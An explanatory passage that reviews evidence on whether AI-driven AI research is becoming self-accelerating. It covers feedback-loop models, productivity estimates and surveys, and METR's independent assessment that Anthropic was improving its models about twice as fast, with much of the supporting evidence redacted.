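Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year. Growth can still be faster than exponential, provided each round brings a larger gain than the last, but capability cannot become infinite at a fixed date.

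Some algorithms also bring their full benefit only on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, $C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T is the computation used for training. With $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless $T$ also increases. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

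More capable models bring in more revenue, which can loosen these limits by paying for more chips and data. This second loop could accelerate progress even when the research loop is too weak to do so, but it works more slowly because factories and power stations take time to build.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three factors:

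$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort from better AI} \times \text{gain in AI from better algorithms} > 1.$$

For the return to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent on it both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds some 6.5 points. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%. (Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.)

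The actual gain is the least certain of the three. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineering. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

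This conclusion is fragile. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of training is counted. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. Other corrections make an acceleration less likely. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months.

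Ramez Naam, a futurist writing on the economist Noah Smith's blog, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. The 15% threshold and the 9% gain imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Much of the difference could come from how much AI helps researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's range corresponds to a total gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points, rather than four times.

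A survey of technical workers gives figures in between. Respondents typically said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast, according to METR (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, found some reasons to doubt even the smaller gains. In an experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed they had worked faster.

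Code volume is also an uncertain measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

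Forethought, a research organisation, was more optimistic about the loop's strength in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which predates most of these figures. The paper argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. A weak loop today does not refute this, because the argument is about fully automated research.

### Research without human help

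Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of how often its models finish research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes through the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but takes the gap as evidence that benchmarks make real research look too easy.

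If an agent succeeds at each quarter-hour step of a long project 86% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes, its chance of getting through eight hours without an error is $0.86^{32}$, or less than 1%. The true figure could be much higher, because an agent can notice an error and try again, or lower if later steps are harder. Naam adds that Anthropic's own chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading over 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely alone.

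These records come from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two papers on how well AI does research. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), in *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, found that AI-generated ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with people's ideas. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, examined four attempts at autonomous research and found a range of weaknesses, both in judging what is worth pursuing and in carrying it out. An AI system may therefore propose an attractive idea and still be unable to turn it into a sound study, although four attempts are too few to show how often that happens.

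### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most detailed outside evidence about AI's effect on a company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

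METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

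That interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An earlier Anthropic figure of 1.7 was lower because it left out models the company had not yet released.

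METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. Its very uncertain guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If these estimates are accurate, the doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the two models were less than about 4.5 index points apart. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into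 their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

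A comparison with Anthropic's own August risk report suggests that outside access still made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic described the speed-up as not yet a factor of two in the public version, but called a factor above two plausible in the private one. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

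METR's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is not self-sustaining, though the two are not entirely independent because Cunningham works at METR. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and AI then doubles the effort once. In the simplest version of the model, efficiency at first improves twice as fast. Further ideas then become harder to find, and growth slows back to a tripling each year, leaving efficiency at twice the level it would otherwise have reached. To sustain the faster growth, newer models would have to raise research effort repeatedly.

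thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects this to happen, and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR itself saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, having changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.
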